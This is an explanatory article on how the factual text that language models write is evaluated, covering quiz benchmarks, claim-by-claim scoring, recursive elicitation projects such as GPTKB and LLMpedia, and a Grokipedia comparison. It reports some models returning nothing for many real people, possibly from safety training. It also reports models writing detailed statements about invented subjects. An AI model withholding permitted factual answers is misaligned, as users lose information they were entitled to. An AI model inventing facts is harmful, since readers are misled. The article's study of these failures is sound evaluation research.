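# Evaluating the knowledge that language models write: accuracy, coverage and usefulness beyond quiz benchmarks

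## What generated knowledge is and what a quiz score says about it

Generated knowledge is factual text that a language model writes, such as an explanation, a biography or an encyclopedia article. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a passage word by word, and it learns many facts in the process. Its parametric memory is whatever it can state from training alone, without documents or search. The term comes from the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Unlike a passage retrieved by a search engine, a passage written from parametric memory has no source that a reader can look up, so somebody has to check it afterwards.

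Researchers have mostly measured parametric memory with quizzes. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a quiz built at OpenAI that includes the question of who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The answer is Michio Sugeno, a Japanese engineer who works on fuzzy systems and is little known outside that field. Suppose someone asks a model for a paragraph about Sugeno, and the model writes six sentences covering his birthplace, his training, the university where he taught, a method that bears his name, a book and the 2010 award. The quiz question is relevant only to the clause about the award, and it tests that clause imperfectly because it gives the award and asks for the man, while the paragraph starts from the man. A model can answer the question correctly and still get the other five sentences wrong.

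### How a quiz is graded

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, named this kind of test closed-book question answering, after exams for which students must memorise the material. They took existing question sets that came with documents containing the answers, but gave the model only the questions. The model had to rely on its parameters, whereas an open-book system can look things up in a collection such as Wikipedia. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, uses the term "parametric factuality" for what such a test isolates.

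Each question has one reference answer and is worth one mark. In the older procedure, a program lowercases the model's answer and the reference, removes articles, punctuation and extra spaces, and checks whether the two strings match. Roberts and colleagues read answers that this procedure had marked wrong and found that some were right. For example, it rejects "April 15th" when the reference is "April 15". When the question is where the US launches space shuttles and the reference is just "Florida", it rejects an answer that names a launch pad at the Kennedy Space Center.

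Newer quizzes therefore use a model judge, a language model that marks each response by comparing it with the reference answer. In SimpleQA, the judge marks a response correct if it contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it, and incorrect if any part contradicts the reference answer, even a hedged aside. If the response does neither, for instance because the model declines to answer, the judge marks it "not attempted". Declining to answer is called abstention. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) adds a mark for partially correct answers, such as 25 when the reference answer is 24.8.

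One mark per question is fair only if the question has one answer, so quiz writers try to ensure that it does. Wei and colleagues had their writers ask "which city" or "which company" instead of "where", avoid answers that could change, and link to a web page that supports the answer. A second person then answered each question independently, and they kept the question only if the two answers matched. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) likewise uses only facts that are static or tied to a date. It also requires that Wikipedia support every answer, because a model has probably been trained on Wikipedia.

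These rules make a quiz easy to run and hard to dispute, but they limit what the score can mean. They exclude questions such as why Sugeno's method mattered to other engineers, which has no single short answer. SimpleQA also filtered for difficulty, keeping a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's own models was wrong, and FACTS likewise selected for questions that are hard for models. A score of 40% on such a quiz is useful for comparing models that were given the same questions. It does not estimate the share of a model's factual claims that are correct, because the questions were not a random sample of the claims the model would make.

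In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) call a related problem availability bias, a term they borrow from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A fixed question set covers only the topics its makers thought of, and a model may have a lot of knowledge, or make many errors, on other topics.

Wei and colleagues left open whether accuracy on short answers carries over to long ones. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) point out that a model can give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked for it alone but get it wrong in an account of his life. To test for this, they ask a model five related questions one at a time, then combine the same five in a single longer request.

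### Factuality, faithfulness, coverage and usefulness

A quiz mark is a single judgment of one answer, but a paragraph can succeed in some respects and fail in others. The literature has separate terms for these respects.

Factuality is agreement with what is true in the world, as far as evidence shows. Faithfulness is agreement with a particular source that the model received or cites, whether or not the source is right. *SCOPE* (2025) notes that a text can be factual but unfaithful if it adds true information that the input lacks. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) give an example in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. A BBC article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, and one model's summary placed the election in 2016. The year was correct but unfaithful, because the article never gave it. The same summary called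 the candidate "Zac Goldwin", and no Conservative MP has that name. Maynez and colleagues would accept additions like the year if they are correct, but they report no consensus among researchers on this.

A text can also be faithful to its source and still be false, because the source is wrong. While checking SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues found two reputable websites that give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. A model's faithful summaries of the two pages would contradict each other, so at least one would be false. A paragraph about Sugeno could likewise give the wrong year for his award because it copied the year from an inaccurate web page.

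*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compares a text with the model's training data. If those data stop in September 2023, the model will name the Tokyo games of 2021 as the latest Summer Olympics. That answer has been wrong since the Paris games of 2024, but it agrees with the training data. *HalluLens* reserves the word "hallucination" for text that departs from the training data or the input, so this answer would not count as one. Other researchers use the word for false statements in general. It is therefore a poor guide to what a test measured unless the testers say what they compared the text with.

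Coverage is the share of the facts belonging in a good answer that appear in the text. A paragraph that correctly gives Sugeno's nationality, profession and award but leaves out fuzzy systems has no factual errors and poor coverage. In *LLMPEDIA*, a project in which models write an encyclopedia from memory, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) caution that an article can score well on accuracy and still be incomplete, or mislead through the way it is arranged.

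Usefulness depends on who is reading and why. A correct list of Sugeno's posts and prizes doesn't help a student who wants to know how his method turns rules into a control signal. An explanation of the method might help that student even if it gets the year of a publication wrong. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023) therefore score relevance and helpfulness separately from factuality in *Beyond Factuality*.

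### Claims, verdicts and evidence

The usual way to grade a long text is to break it into claims, short statements that a reader can check one by one. "Michio Sugeno, a Japanese engineer, received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010" contains at least four claims: he is Japanese, he is an engineer, he received the award, and he received it in 2010. If only the year were wrong, marking the whole sentence false would ignore the other claims, which are correct.

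Each claim is then judged supported if the evidence confirms it, refuted if the evidence contradicts it, or undecided if it does neither. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) established this scheme on a large scale, with 185,445 claims that annotators judged against Wikipedia. In one example, the claim is "Shakira is Canadian" and Wikipedia describes her as a Colombian singer. Because people can hold two citizenships, the guidelines told annotators to leave the claim undecided unless they found something more explicit, such as a refusal of Canadian citizenship. An undecided verdict therefore means only that the evidence is insufficient. Such verdicts may be common for a little-known scientist, since true details of his life may appear on no page that the evaluator searches.

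Deciding whether a passage supports a claim is a problem of textual entailment. A passage entails a claim if a reader who accepts the passage would have good reason to accept the claim. It can also contradict the claim or be neutral towards it, and these three relations correspond to the three verdicts. A plain entailment test supplies the passage, but a fact-checker has to find it first, a step known as retrieval. The system that Thorne and colleagues built searches for likely documents, picks out the most relevant sentences and then tests for entailment. Some claims need more than one passage. To confirm that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the United States, a checker needs one page that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that gives the county's rank. If the search misses either page, the claim comes out undecided, just as it would if the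 evidence did not exist.

People can do all this, but slowly, so at scale a model does the judging, and its instructions matter. Hu and colleagues instruct their judge to decide only whether the search results entail a statement, without using its own knowledge of the subject. A judge that used its own knowledge would tend to accept any error it shared with the model being tested.

Two ratios turn the verdicts into scores:

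- factual precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the text
- coverage, or factual recall = expected facts that the text contains ÷ all expected facts

Suppose the Sugeno paragraph yields ten claims, of which the evidence supports seven, refutes one and leaves two undecided. Its factual precision is 0.7. If an evaluator has listed twelve facts that a short biography should contain, and six of them appear in the paragraph, its coverage is 0.5. Cutting the text down to two supported claims from the list would raise precision to 1.0 but lower coverage to about 0.17, so a text can improve on either measure alone without becoming more useful. Precision also depends on how finely the evaluator splits the sentences into claims, and coverage depends on who drew up the list.

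### From fill-in probes to whole articles

The study of factual knowledge in language models took shape when Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) asked, in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, whether a model could stand in for a database of facts. Such a database stores triples, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). By their definition, a model knows this fact if it can fill the gap in "Dante was born in ___". Their test, LAMA, drew on biographical facts from Wikipedia, 41 relations from the database Wikidata, common-sense relations from a collection called ConceptNet, and 305 reading-comprehension questions that they rewrote as sentences with a gap. For each gap, the model ranked a shared vocabulary of about 21,000 words. The measure, precision at *k*, is the share of facts for which the right word is among the top *k*.

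Petroni and colleagues wrote one template by hand for each relation. A different wording might have brought out a fact that theirs missed, so they regarded the score as a lower bound on what the model knows. That argument depends on their definition of knowing, since, as they acknowledge, a model may fill a gap correctly only because a name and a city often occur together in its training text. LAMA also allowed only answers of a single token (the unit of text a model processes, usually a word or part of one), which ruled out "Michio Sugeno".

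A year later, closed-book question answering removed the templates and the one-token limit, but it still began from facts that somebody had already written down. Another line of work let models write more freely to help answer questions. *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) had a model write up to twenty statements related to a question. A second model then answered the question once with each statement and once with none, and the method kept the answer given with the highest confidence. For a question about how many wings penguins have, a good statement would be that birds have two wings and a penguin is a bird.

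Yu, Iter and colleagues (2022), in *Generate rather than Retrieve*, went further and replaced retrieved passages with whole documents that the model wrote. In symbols, the probability of an answer *a* to a question *q* becomes

p(a | q) = Σᵢ p(a | dᵢ, q) · p(dᵢ | q),

where each *dᵢ* is a possible background document. Nobody can sum over all possible documents, so in the simplest version the model writes one and then answers from it. Yu and colleagues scored the final answers, and also counted how often a generated document contained the right answer. Neither measure would notice a document that included the right name among several invented details.

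In 2023 researchers began studying the text itself. Chen and colleagues examined its usefulness, and Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced the claim-by-claim scoring of biographies that much later work builds on. Hu and colleagues then addressed the choice of subjects with recursive elicitation, which asks a model about one subject, then about every subject its answer names, and so on, so that the model's own associations determine what comes up. They used the method to collect triples, and Saeed and Razniewski extended it to full articles. *LLMpedia* (2026), the main paper on that project, argues that encyclopedia articles are open enough to escape the bias of chosen questions and regular enough to check claim by claim.

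### The evaluator's tasks

To judge the paragraph about Sugeno and thousands like it, an evaluator first chooses which subjects the model should write about, since writing about famous people tests different things from writing about obscure ones. The evaluator then splits each text into claims, finds evidence and assigns verdicts. If the model worked from documents or cites them, the evaluator separately checks whether the text is faithful to them. The evaluator combines the verdicts into a score that rewards accuracy without favoring models that say little, and uses a separate test to find out whether the text helps readers accomplish a task. The next step is to identify which kinds of errors the model makes and where in its texts they occur. Software now does most of this work, so the evaluator also has to check whether the score matches the judgments of careful human readers. It is worth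 comparing the score with quiz results, to see whether the two rank models in the same order, only after these steps are complete.

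## Choosing what the model writes about

Changing the subjects a model writes about can affect its score more than changing the model does. For LLMpedia, Saeed and Razniewski had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, write encyclopedia articles. Wikipedia supported 86% of the claims checked when the subjects came from the most heavily edited pages of the English Wikipedia, but only 56% when the model had reached the subjects by itself, six links from its starting point. When three models wrote about the same list of subjects, the best and worst scores differed by less than ten points.

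Subjects can come from prompts that somebody draws up in advance, from the questions people put to chatbots, or from the model's own output.

### Prompt sets and user queries

FActScore, a test by Min and colleagues, asks models for short biographies of people ranging from very well known to very obscure, which shows how accuracy falls as people become less known. Biographies suit claim-by-claim checking because they consist largely of dates, jobs and places. But the score measures accuracy only about people, and only those who have a Wikipedia page, since that page supplies the evidence.

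People may also be an unusual subject for current models. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) introduces BeQu, a benchmark that asks a model for everything it knows about a subject. It compares three models on ten domains with 100 subjects each, and people were the weakest domain for all three. GPT-5.4 scored 0.54 on events and 0.23 on people, on a scale that combines precision and coverage. It returned nothing for 32 of the 100 people, compared with at most 16 subjects in any other domain. Evidence supported 82% of what it wrote about people, however. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training makes the model less likely to write about individuals. If they are right, a biography test partly measures this effect of safety training.

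LongFact is broader, with 2,280 prompts on 38 topics. GPT-4 wrote the prompts, half of them about concepts and half about particular things such as places and events. A set of prompts written by a model probably favors subjects that are common in that model's training text.

FactBench takes its requests from real conversations between people and chatbots. It kept requests that were useful and could be checked against evidence, then looked for those that models tended to get wrong. These requests are closer to what people want to know than a list of biographies is. But because FactBench, like SimpleQA, selected for difficulty, it doesn't estimate how often users meet an error. Its conversations also come only from people who happened to use the chatbots that recorded them.

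A model proposed the prompts in FACTORY, and people then checked that each one asked for facts, had an answer and was unambiguous. This check removes flawed machine-written questions, which can themselves cause bad answers. The prompts are also deliberately hard. FACTORY reports that about 40% of the claims in strong models' responses were not factual, compared with about 10% on earlier prompt sets.

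The main part of BeQu starts from 10,000 Wikipedia titles drawn at random. Giordano and Razniewski then keep only titles whose article has at least 2,000 characters, whose Wikidata entry has at least ten statements, and which a model judge finds informative, unambiguous and suitable. The random draw keeps the designer's preferences out of the sample, but the sample still reflects what Wikipedia's editors chose to write about. The filters also remove many of the short articles on obscure subjects, where models would probably do worst.

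BeQu also includes 100 subjects that do not exist, such as the "Valdora Strait" and the "Milan Flying Public Transport System". The prompt asks for an empty list if the model does not know the subject, so that is the correct response here. GPT-5.4 produced 213 statements about 22 of the invented subjects, DeepSeek V3.2 produced 1,944 about 43, and Llama 4 Scout produced 617 about 91. A sample of Wikipedia titles, however large, cannot show whether a model makes statements about invented subjects.

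### Availability bias

Hu and colleagues set out to remove availability bias, the limit that a test finds only what its designer thought to ask about. When they let GPT-4o-mini, an earlier small model from OpenAI, generate statements without restricting the topic, it produced 342,000 about the historical significance of things, 84,000 about art styles and 24,000 about people's hobbies. Wikidata has no property for any of these, so a quiz built from it could not have covered them.

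Open prompts remove part of the bias. A prompt such as "Tell me everything you know about Martin Luther King" lets the model choose the facts, though the designer still chooses the subject. Recursive elicitation lets the model choose the subjects too.

### Recursive elicitation step by step

The procedure, as Hu and colleagues ran it to build a collection called GPTKB, has five parts.

1. **Seed.** The evaluator picks one starting subject. Theirs was Vannevar Bush, the American engineer who described a system of linked documents in 1945.
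2. **Answer.** The evaluator asks the model for all the facts it knows about the subject, as triples of the kind that databases store. The prompt suggests 50 to 100 triples or more for very popular subjects and 5 or 10 for less popular ones. It allows an empty list for a subject the model does not know.
3. **Entity filtering.** The last element of each triple may be a name, such as MIT or Bush's birthplace of Everett, Massachusetts, or it may be a date or a phrase. The same model sorts the names from the rest, and only the names go forward. In early attempts without a good filter, the process ran away into translations and other facts about words.
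4. **Deduplication.** "John F. Kennedy" and "John Fitzgerald Kennedy" should count as one subject. GPTKB dealt with this only after the questioning was over, and only for people. It merged two entries if they had the same birth date, very similar names and 30% of their triples in common.
5. **Queue.** New names join a queue, and the model answers for each in turn. Subjects one link from the seed come first, then those two links away, and so on, so every subject has a distance from the seed, counted in hops. The run ends when the queue is empty or the evaluator stops it.

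From Bush the process reached Alan Turing in two hops and Kyoto in three.

In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) tested whether such a process ends and whether it gives the same result twice. They used topics narrow enough for repeated runs (ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory* and the German stock index DAX 40). With GPT-4.1-mini and English prompts, all 30 basic runs ended by themselves. Babylon runs in Italian, German and French were still going after 96 hours, largely because the model kept producing slightly different names for things it had already covered. Runs with three other models did not end either. One of those models kept lengthening a Babylonian name by repeating the syllable "mu", and each longer version counted as a new subject.

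The choice of seed mattered little. Babylon runs from ten different seeds resembled one another about as much as ten runs from the same seed did. Repeated runs each produced about 1,670 subjects, but two runs had only a third of their names in common (shared names divided by all names in either run). Some of the difference is wording, such as "Marduk Temple" in one run and "Temple of Marduk" in another. If near-identical names count as matches, about 58% of the subjects in one run also appear in another. Exact overlap was 51% for the most popular quarter of subjects and 22% for those missing from Wikidata. A single run is therefore a fairly good guide to which well-known subjects a model will bring up, but it is a poor guide to the obscure ones.

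Recursive elicitation is biased toward some subjects. GPTKB records 119,000 people as American and 35,000 as British, but only 7,000 as Indian and 3,000 as Chinese. The prompt also affects how many triples the model writes for each subject. 860,000 subjects have 10 triples and 66,000 have 50, and the prompt mentions both numbers. Because only named things enter the queue, a question like how a fuzzy controller turns rules into a signal never becomes a subject. The evaluator no longer picks the subjects, but still influences the output by choosing the prompt and the filter.

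### GPTKB and its successors

To build GPTKB, Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about 5.8 million names and got a non-empty answer for half of them. They stopped the run at a depth of ten, after 27 hours, with 101 million triples on 2.9 million entities. The work cost $3,500, including trial runs.

A second model, Llama-3.1-70B, read web search results for each of 1,000 sampled entities and judged 74% of the entities verifiable, 9% plausible and 17% unverifiable. Some of the worst cases were fictional characters in made-up series, such as "Agent 71" followed by "Agent 72". Llama-3.1-70B also read five search snippets for each of 1,000 sampled triples and judged 31% of the triples true, 61% plausible, 1% implausible and 7% false.

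"Plausible" here means roughly that the snippets fit the statement without confirming it. About 31% of the claims were supported, 7% were refuted and 62% were undecided. Five snippets are thin evidence, but a comparison with other models suggests that this only partly explains the undecided share. On similar-sized sets of about 20,000 entities, web evidence confirmed 38% of triples from GPT-4o-mini, 69% from Llama-3.1-70B and 78% from the larger GPT-4o. The stronger models wrote about somewhat better-documented entities, but the difference was hardly large enough to double the rate, so many of GPT-4o-mini's undecided triples were probably wrong or too vague to confirm.

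The group repeated the exercise with newer models. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1, and *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to build GPTKB 2.0. An automated judge assessed 1,000 triples from each version using web evidence.

| Version | Model | Entities | Triples | API cost | True | Plausible | Implausible | False |
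|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB | GPT-4o-mini | 2.9M | 101M | $3,500 | 31% | 61% | 1% | 7% |
| GPTKB v1.5 | GPT-4.1 | 6.1M | 100M | $14,136 | 75.5% | 5.0% | not used | 19.5% |
| GPTKB 2.0 | GPT-5.1 | 1.6M | 38.4M | $6,992 | 92.8% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

Some of the rise from 31% to 92.8% surely reflects better models. But between the first two versions the false share nearly tripled while the plausible share fell sharply, which is hard to explain unless the line between "plausible" and "false" moved. GPTKB 2.0 also gave the judge a short description of each subject. Without one, a triple about "Munich" is hard to check if the judge can't tell which Munich it concerns. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), a demonstration paper, reports that the same kind of judge found only 80.0% true and 7.7% false without the descriptions.

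GPTKB 2.0 was built to resolve that ambiguity. Earlier versions identified a subject by its name alone, so the city of Munich and the 2005 film *Munich* became one entry, while "Île-de-France" and "Île-de-France region" became two. GPTKB 2.0 gives each entity an identifier, a description and a list of alternative names. When a name comes up, a model is given the triple it came from and the five most similar existing entries, and either matches the name to one of them or marks it as new. For example, if the triple lists "Munich" among Mathieu Amalric's notable works, the name should be matched to the film, not the city. Each new entry gets a description and is compared a second time with entries of the same name.

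If entities had been identified by name alone, the collection would have had 2.3 million entries instead of 1.6 million, and 131,990 entities would have shared an entry with something else. Merging duplicates and separating entities that share a name reduced the number of entities listed as members of the Eurozone from 365 to 30; the true number is 21. Duplicates distort an evaluation by counting a subject twice, and merged entries mix facts about two subjects, which makes true statements look false. Some errors remain after the repair. In a human check of 100 alternative names, nine pointed to the wrong entity.

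*GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) turned the procedure into a web tool. Earlier collections were expensive single runs, each with one model, one seed and one language. Users of the tool can choose a model, topic, seed and language, set a limit on cost or size, and watch the queue grow or shrink. One run on Germany finished after 6.3 days with 29,423 entities. Runs on San Francisco with the same model, Gemma 4 26B, produced 63,900 facts in Spanish and 51,200 in English, so even the language of the prompt affects how much knowledge a model appears to have. Disambiguation, with 78% of sampled merges correct, was less reliable than in GPTKB 2.0. Giordano and colleagues treat the output as a lower bound on a model's knowledge, as Petroni and colleagues did with their templates.

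### LLMpedia

LLMpedia applies recursive elicitation to prose. For each subject, the model proposes six or seven section headings, writes an article under them and links names that might deserve their own articles. Starting from the subject Vannevar Bush, GPT-5-mini wrote 1,008,947 articles. Llama-3.3-70B and a DeepSeek-V3 model, whose parameters are public, wrote about 120,000 each. Smaller runs on chosen topics bring the total to about 1.3 million.

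GPT-5-mini's articles contained 70 million links, mostly to subjects it had already mentioned. The pipeline first merged spelling variants such as "U.S." and "US". The model then dropped generic terms such as "engineer" and compared the openings of articles whose names were close in meaning. About 1.06 million new subjects, or 1.5% of the links, reached the queue. The pipeline still merges two different places if both appear as "Dresden".

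Checking every article would have been too expensive, so Saeed and Razniewski audited 20,092 claims from articles on 2,010 subjects. A small model, GPT-4.1-nano, took up to ten claims from each article and compared them with Wikipedia's page on the subject. For subjects without a Wikipedia page, it used other web pages, mainly from a list of 133 vetted sites.

Support fell steadily with distance from the seed, from 94.0% at one hop to 84.6% at two, 72.6% at four and 56.0% at six. The one-hop figure is based on only ten subjects, but each later figure is based on more than a hundred. Over the same distance, the undecided share rose from 4.0% to 43.0%, while the refuted share never exceeded 2%. The share of subjects with a Wikipedia page fell from 100% to about half.

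The results for GPT-5-mini show how much depends on the sample:

| Subjects of the articles | Evidence | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects that all three models wrote about | Wikipedia | 88.6% |
| Most-edited Wikipedia articles | Wikipedia | 86.0% |
| Sample of the model's first 120,000 subjects | Wikipedia | 78.6% |
| Random sample of all its subjects | Wikipedia | 68.4% |
| Subjects six hops from the seed | Wikipedia | 56.0% |
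| Randomly sampled subjects absent from Wikipedia | Vetted web pages | 57.6% |

In the best-known result, from the random sample, 68.4% of claims were supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% undecided. The two LLMpedia papers describe this sample differently. The main paper's abstract says that the figure applies to subjects covered by Wikipedia, while the demonstration paper gives it for "a uniform random sample". The main paper's results confirm the abstract's description. Saeed and Razniewski drew 1,000 subjects at random, found 567 of them on Wikipedia, and calculated the 68.4% from those 567 alone.

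The figure would be lower for the whole random sample of 1,000 subjects. Of the other 433 subjects, 311 had usable evidence on the web, and 57.6% of the claims about those 311 were supported. The remaining 122 had no usable evidence. If all claims about them count as undecided, about 57% of claims across the whole sample are supported. The figure for subjects on Wikipedia has also changed between versions of the paper. The abstract that Saeed and Razniewski posted in March 2026 gave 74.7%.

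### What "silence" means

The demonstration paper sums up the results by calling a model's dominant failure "silence, not error". "Silence" here refers to gaps in the evidence rather than omissions by the model. The 30.5% consists of claims that GPT-5-mini wrote and the evidence neither confirmed nor contradicted. LLMpedia does not measure omissions, and Saeed and Razniewski warn that a missing fact doesn't show that the model lacks it.

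The papers lean towards the view that the undecided claims are not errors. The main paper says that far from the seed the model "is not asserting more falsehoods", and that the evaluation merely fails to reach the model's knowledge. The evidence does not establish this. A claim counts as refuted only if evidence contradicts it, and evidence will rarely contradict a made-up detail about a little-known society, because reference works seldom list things that did not happen. A wholly invented subject would produce almost only undecided claims, and BeQu found that models do write about invented subjects. A refuted share below 2% is therefore compatible with a good deal of fabrication. The abstract of the demonstration paper is more careful, and says that the evidence cannot distinguish obscure knowledge from plausible hallucination.

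Some undecided claims are clearly true. Of the ten claims taken from the article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four and left six undecided. Web pages then supported five of those six. One article proves little about the rest, but in this case the verdict depended on where the judge looked. The judge also searches only by subject name, so it can miss a fact that Wikipedia gives on another page.

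### The comparison with MMLU

Saeed and Razniewski compare the 68.4% with scores on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, where leading models score above 90%. They report a gap of more than 21 points and treat it as evidence of availability bias.

The two percentages measure different things. Every MMLU question has an answer key, so every response is either right or wrong, while the LLMpedia score also counts undecided claims. Leaving those claims out raises the LLMpedia score to 97.1%, well above 90%, but that figure is no fairer because it drops the claims that are hardest to check. If the judge's verdicts are correct, the share of true claims could be anywhere from 68% to 99%. The gap between the two scores disappears if about seven in ten undecided claims are true.

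The tasks also differ. In a multiple-choice exam, a model has to answer the questions set, but it can pick out the right option without being able to produce it. When writing an article, it has to produce the facts itself, though it can stick to safe statements. The size of the gap also depends on the sample. For subjects that all three models chose, GPT-5-mini's supported share was 88.6%, which leaves almost no gap.

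LLMpedia does provide good evidence for a more modest conclusion, that a test confined to familiar subjects would miss a drop in the supported share. With the same checking method, GPT-5-mini's supported share is ten points lower on a sample of its own subjects than on the subjects that all three models chose. For Llama, the drop is almost fifteen points. The cause could be fabrication or a shortage of evidence.

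### Do different models know different things?

Only 20,417 subjects appear in all three of the 120,000-article collections, or 7.3% of the subjects that appear in at least one. Saeed and Razniewski interpret this small overlap as a real difference in what the models know. They cite repeated runs by Giordano and Razniewski to argue that it isn't due to chance.

Those runs give weaker support for that reading. The 7.3% is a share of the combined list; as a share of each model's own list, the overlap is 17%. In the Babylon tests, three runs of the same model had between 564 and 689 names in common, out of about 1,670 per run (roughly 34% to 41%), so most names did not recur even with the same model. Three different models overlap less than three runs of one model, which suggests that some of the difference comes from the models themselves. It is hard to say how much, because the Babylon runs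 went to completion on a narrow topic, while LLMpedia compares unfinished runs on all topics. A better baseline would be three runs of GPT-5-mini, each cut off at 120,000 subjects.

Even a real difference in the subjects two models write about does not necessarily reflect a difference in knowledge. Llama may be able to write a decent article on a subject that only GPT-5-mini happened to link to. Recursive elicitation records only the subjects a model brings up, so checking this would require prompting Llama about the subject directly.

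### Fixed topics and personas

Saeed and Razniewski also ran all three models on three set topics: ancient Babylon, the US civil rights movement and Dutch colonization in Southeast Asia. Fewer than 3% of claims were refuted for every model and topic. The share of undecided claims was highest for Llama on Dutch colonization, at 35.1%, and Wikipedia covers fewer of the subjects in that topic.

In these runs, each model wrote as a neutral scientist, as a left-leaning author and as a conservative one. On Dutch colonization, the left-leaning articles used words such as "plunder" and "dispossession" 5.6 more times per thousand words than the conservative articles, which gave more space to development. The persona also influenced which subjects the model linked to, and therefore which articles it wrote next. For the same model and topic, factual precision differed by at most 3.6 points between personas,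 so an encyclopedia can lean noticeably to one side with little change in its precision score.

### Grokipedia

Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in 2025, is the most prominent encyclopedia written by a language model. xAI has not explained how it produces the articles. To compare Grokipedia with LLMpedia, Saeed and Razniewski took 1,000 of the most-edited Wikipedia articles that Grokipedia also covers and had GPT-5-mini write its own versions from memory.

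Wikipedia supported 86.0% of the claims sampled from GPT-5-mini's articles and refuted 0.8%. For Grokipedia, it supported 79.1% and refuted 1.8%. The gap was smaller when claims were checked against vetted web pages, which supported 76.3% of GPT-5-mini's and 73.4% of Grokipedia's. Yet Grokipedia's wording was much closer to Wikipedia's, scoring 0.49 against GPT-5-mini's 0.26 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to rarer words. Saeed and Razniewski use the term "retrieval trap" for the risk that text close to Wikipedia's wording looks more reliable than it is.

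The comparison shows that similar wording does not guarantee accuracy, but it is weaker evidence for ranking the two encyclopedias. Grokipedia's articles average 7,376 words and GPT-5-mini's 2,016, yet the judge took at most ten claims from each article. A longer article has room for finer detail, which Wikipedia's page is less likely to contain, and most of Grokipedia's deficit when checked against Wikipedia comes from undecided claims (19.1%, compared with 13.3% for GPT-5-mini). Length is a weaker explanation for the difference in refuted claims, though that difference is one claim in a hundred. The comparison also used heavily edited articles, where Wikipedia is fullest and a model has probably seen the most text, so it doesn't show how either encyclopedia does on a subject like Michio Sugeno.

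## Splitting the text into claims that can be checked

Once a model has written its paragraph about Michio Sugeno, the evaluator has to turn the prose into claims. Suppose the paragraph contains this sentence, which has a pronoun, a date, an opinion and a reason:

> In 1985 he and Tomohiro Takagi published an elegant method of fuzzy control, which engineers in many countries adopted because each of its rules ends in a linear equation.

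Cutting it into very small pieces gives six claims:

- He published a method of fuzzy control.
- Tomohiro Takagi published it with him.
- They published it in 1985.
- The method is elegant.
- Engineers in many countries adopted the method.
- Each of the method's rules ends in a linear equation.

The first claim says "he" without naming the person, so a web search for it could return results about anyone. Nobody can check the fourth. Splitting the sentence also removed the word "because", so checking all six claims would not show whether the sentence gives the right reason for the method's success.

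A different split resolves the pronouns, drops the opinion, keeps the date with the event and gives the reason a claim of its own:

- Michio Sugeno and Tomohiro Takagi published a method of fuzzy control in 1985.
- Engineers in many countries adopted the Takagi–Sugeno method.
- Each rule in the Takagi–Sugeno method ends in a linear equation.
- Engineers adopted the Takagi–Sugeno method because each of its rules ends in a linear equation.

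Now suppose the evidence confirms everything in the sentence except the reason and the elegance. The factual precision of this one sentence depends entirely on the split:

| Split | Supported claims | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence as one claim | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| Smallest pieces, opinion kept | 5 of 6 | 0.83 |
| Smallest pieces, opinion dropped | 5 of 5 | 1.0 |
| Longer claims, with one for the reason | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |

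The last split also has a drawback. If the year were the only error, its whole first claim would be marked wrong, and the two correct names would get no credit.

### From atomic facts to verifiable claims

Min and colleagues call the claims in FActScore atomic facts because each should convey a single piece of information. They split sentences into these facts because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 of them on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Some earlier evaluators had counted mixed sentences as unsupported, and others had labelled them "partly supported", which annotators may apply inconsistently. In the human evaluation, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, split the sentences and annotators corrected the results.

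FActScore splits each sentence into claims without using the sentences around it, so a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty yields the claim "His notable film credits include The Game". The missing name does little harm in FActScore because every claim is checked against the Wikipedia page of a known person.

SAFE, an evaluator released in 2024 with the LongFact prompts, checks claims with Google Search instead, so each claim must make sense on its own. It reuses FActScore's splitting instructions and adds two steps. A model first rewrites each claim to replace pronouns and vague references with names, then decides whether the claim is relevant enough to check.

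In *VeriScore*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) ran these steps on five texts and found that the relevance check removed 11% of 211 claims. Of the removed claims, 58% were relevant, including one that gave the building dates of a castle in Sicily in answer to a question about beautiful castles. The rest were tautologies or not really claims. Five texts make a small sample, but a filter that removes more good claims than bad ones is hard to justify, especially since SAFE needed 35 minutes to process 100 claims one after another with GPT-4.

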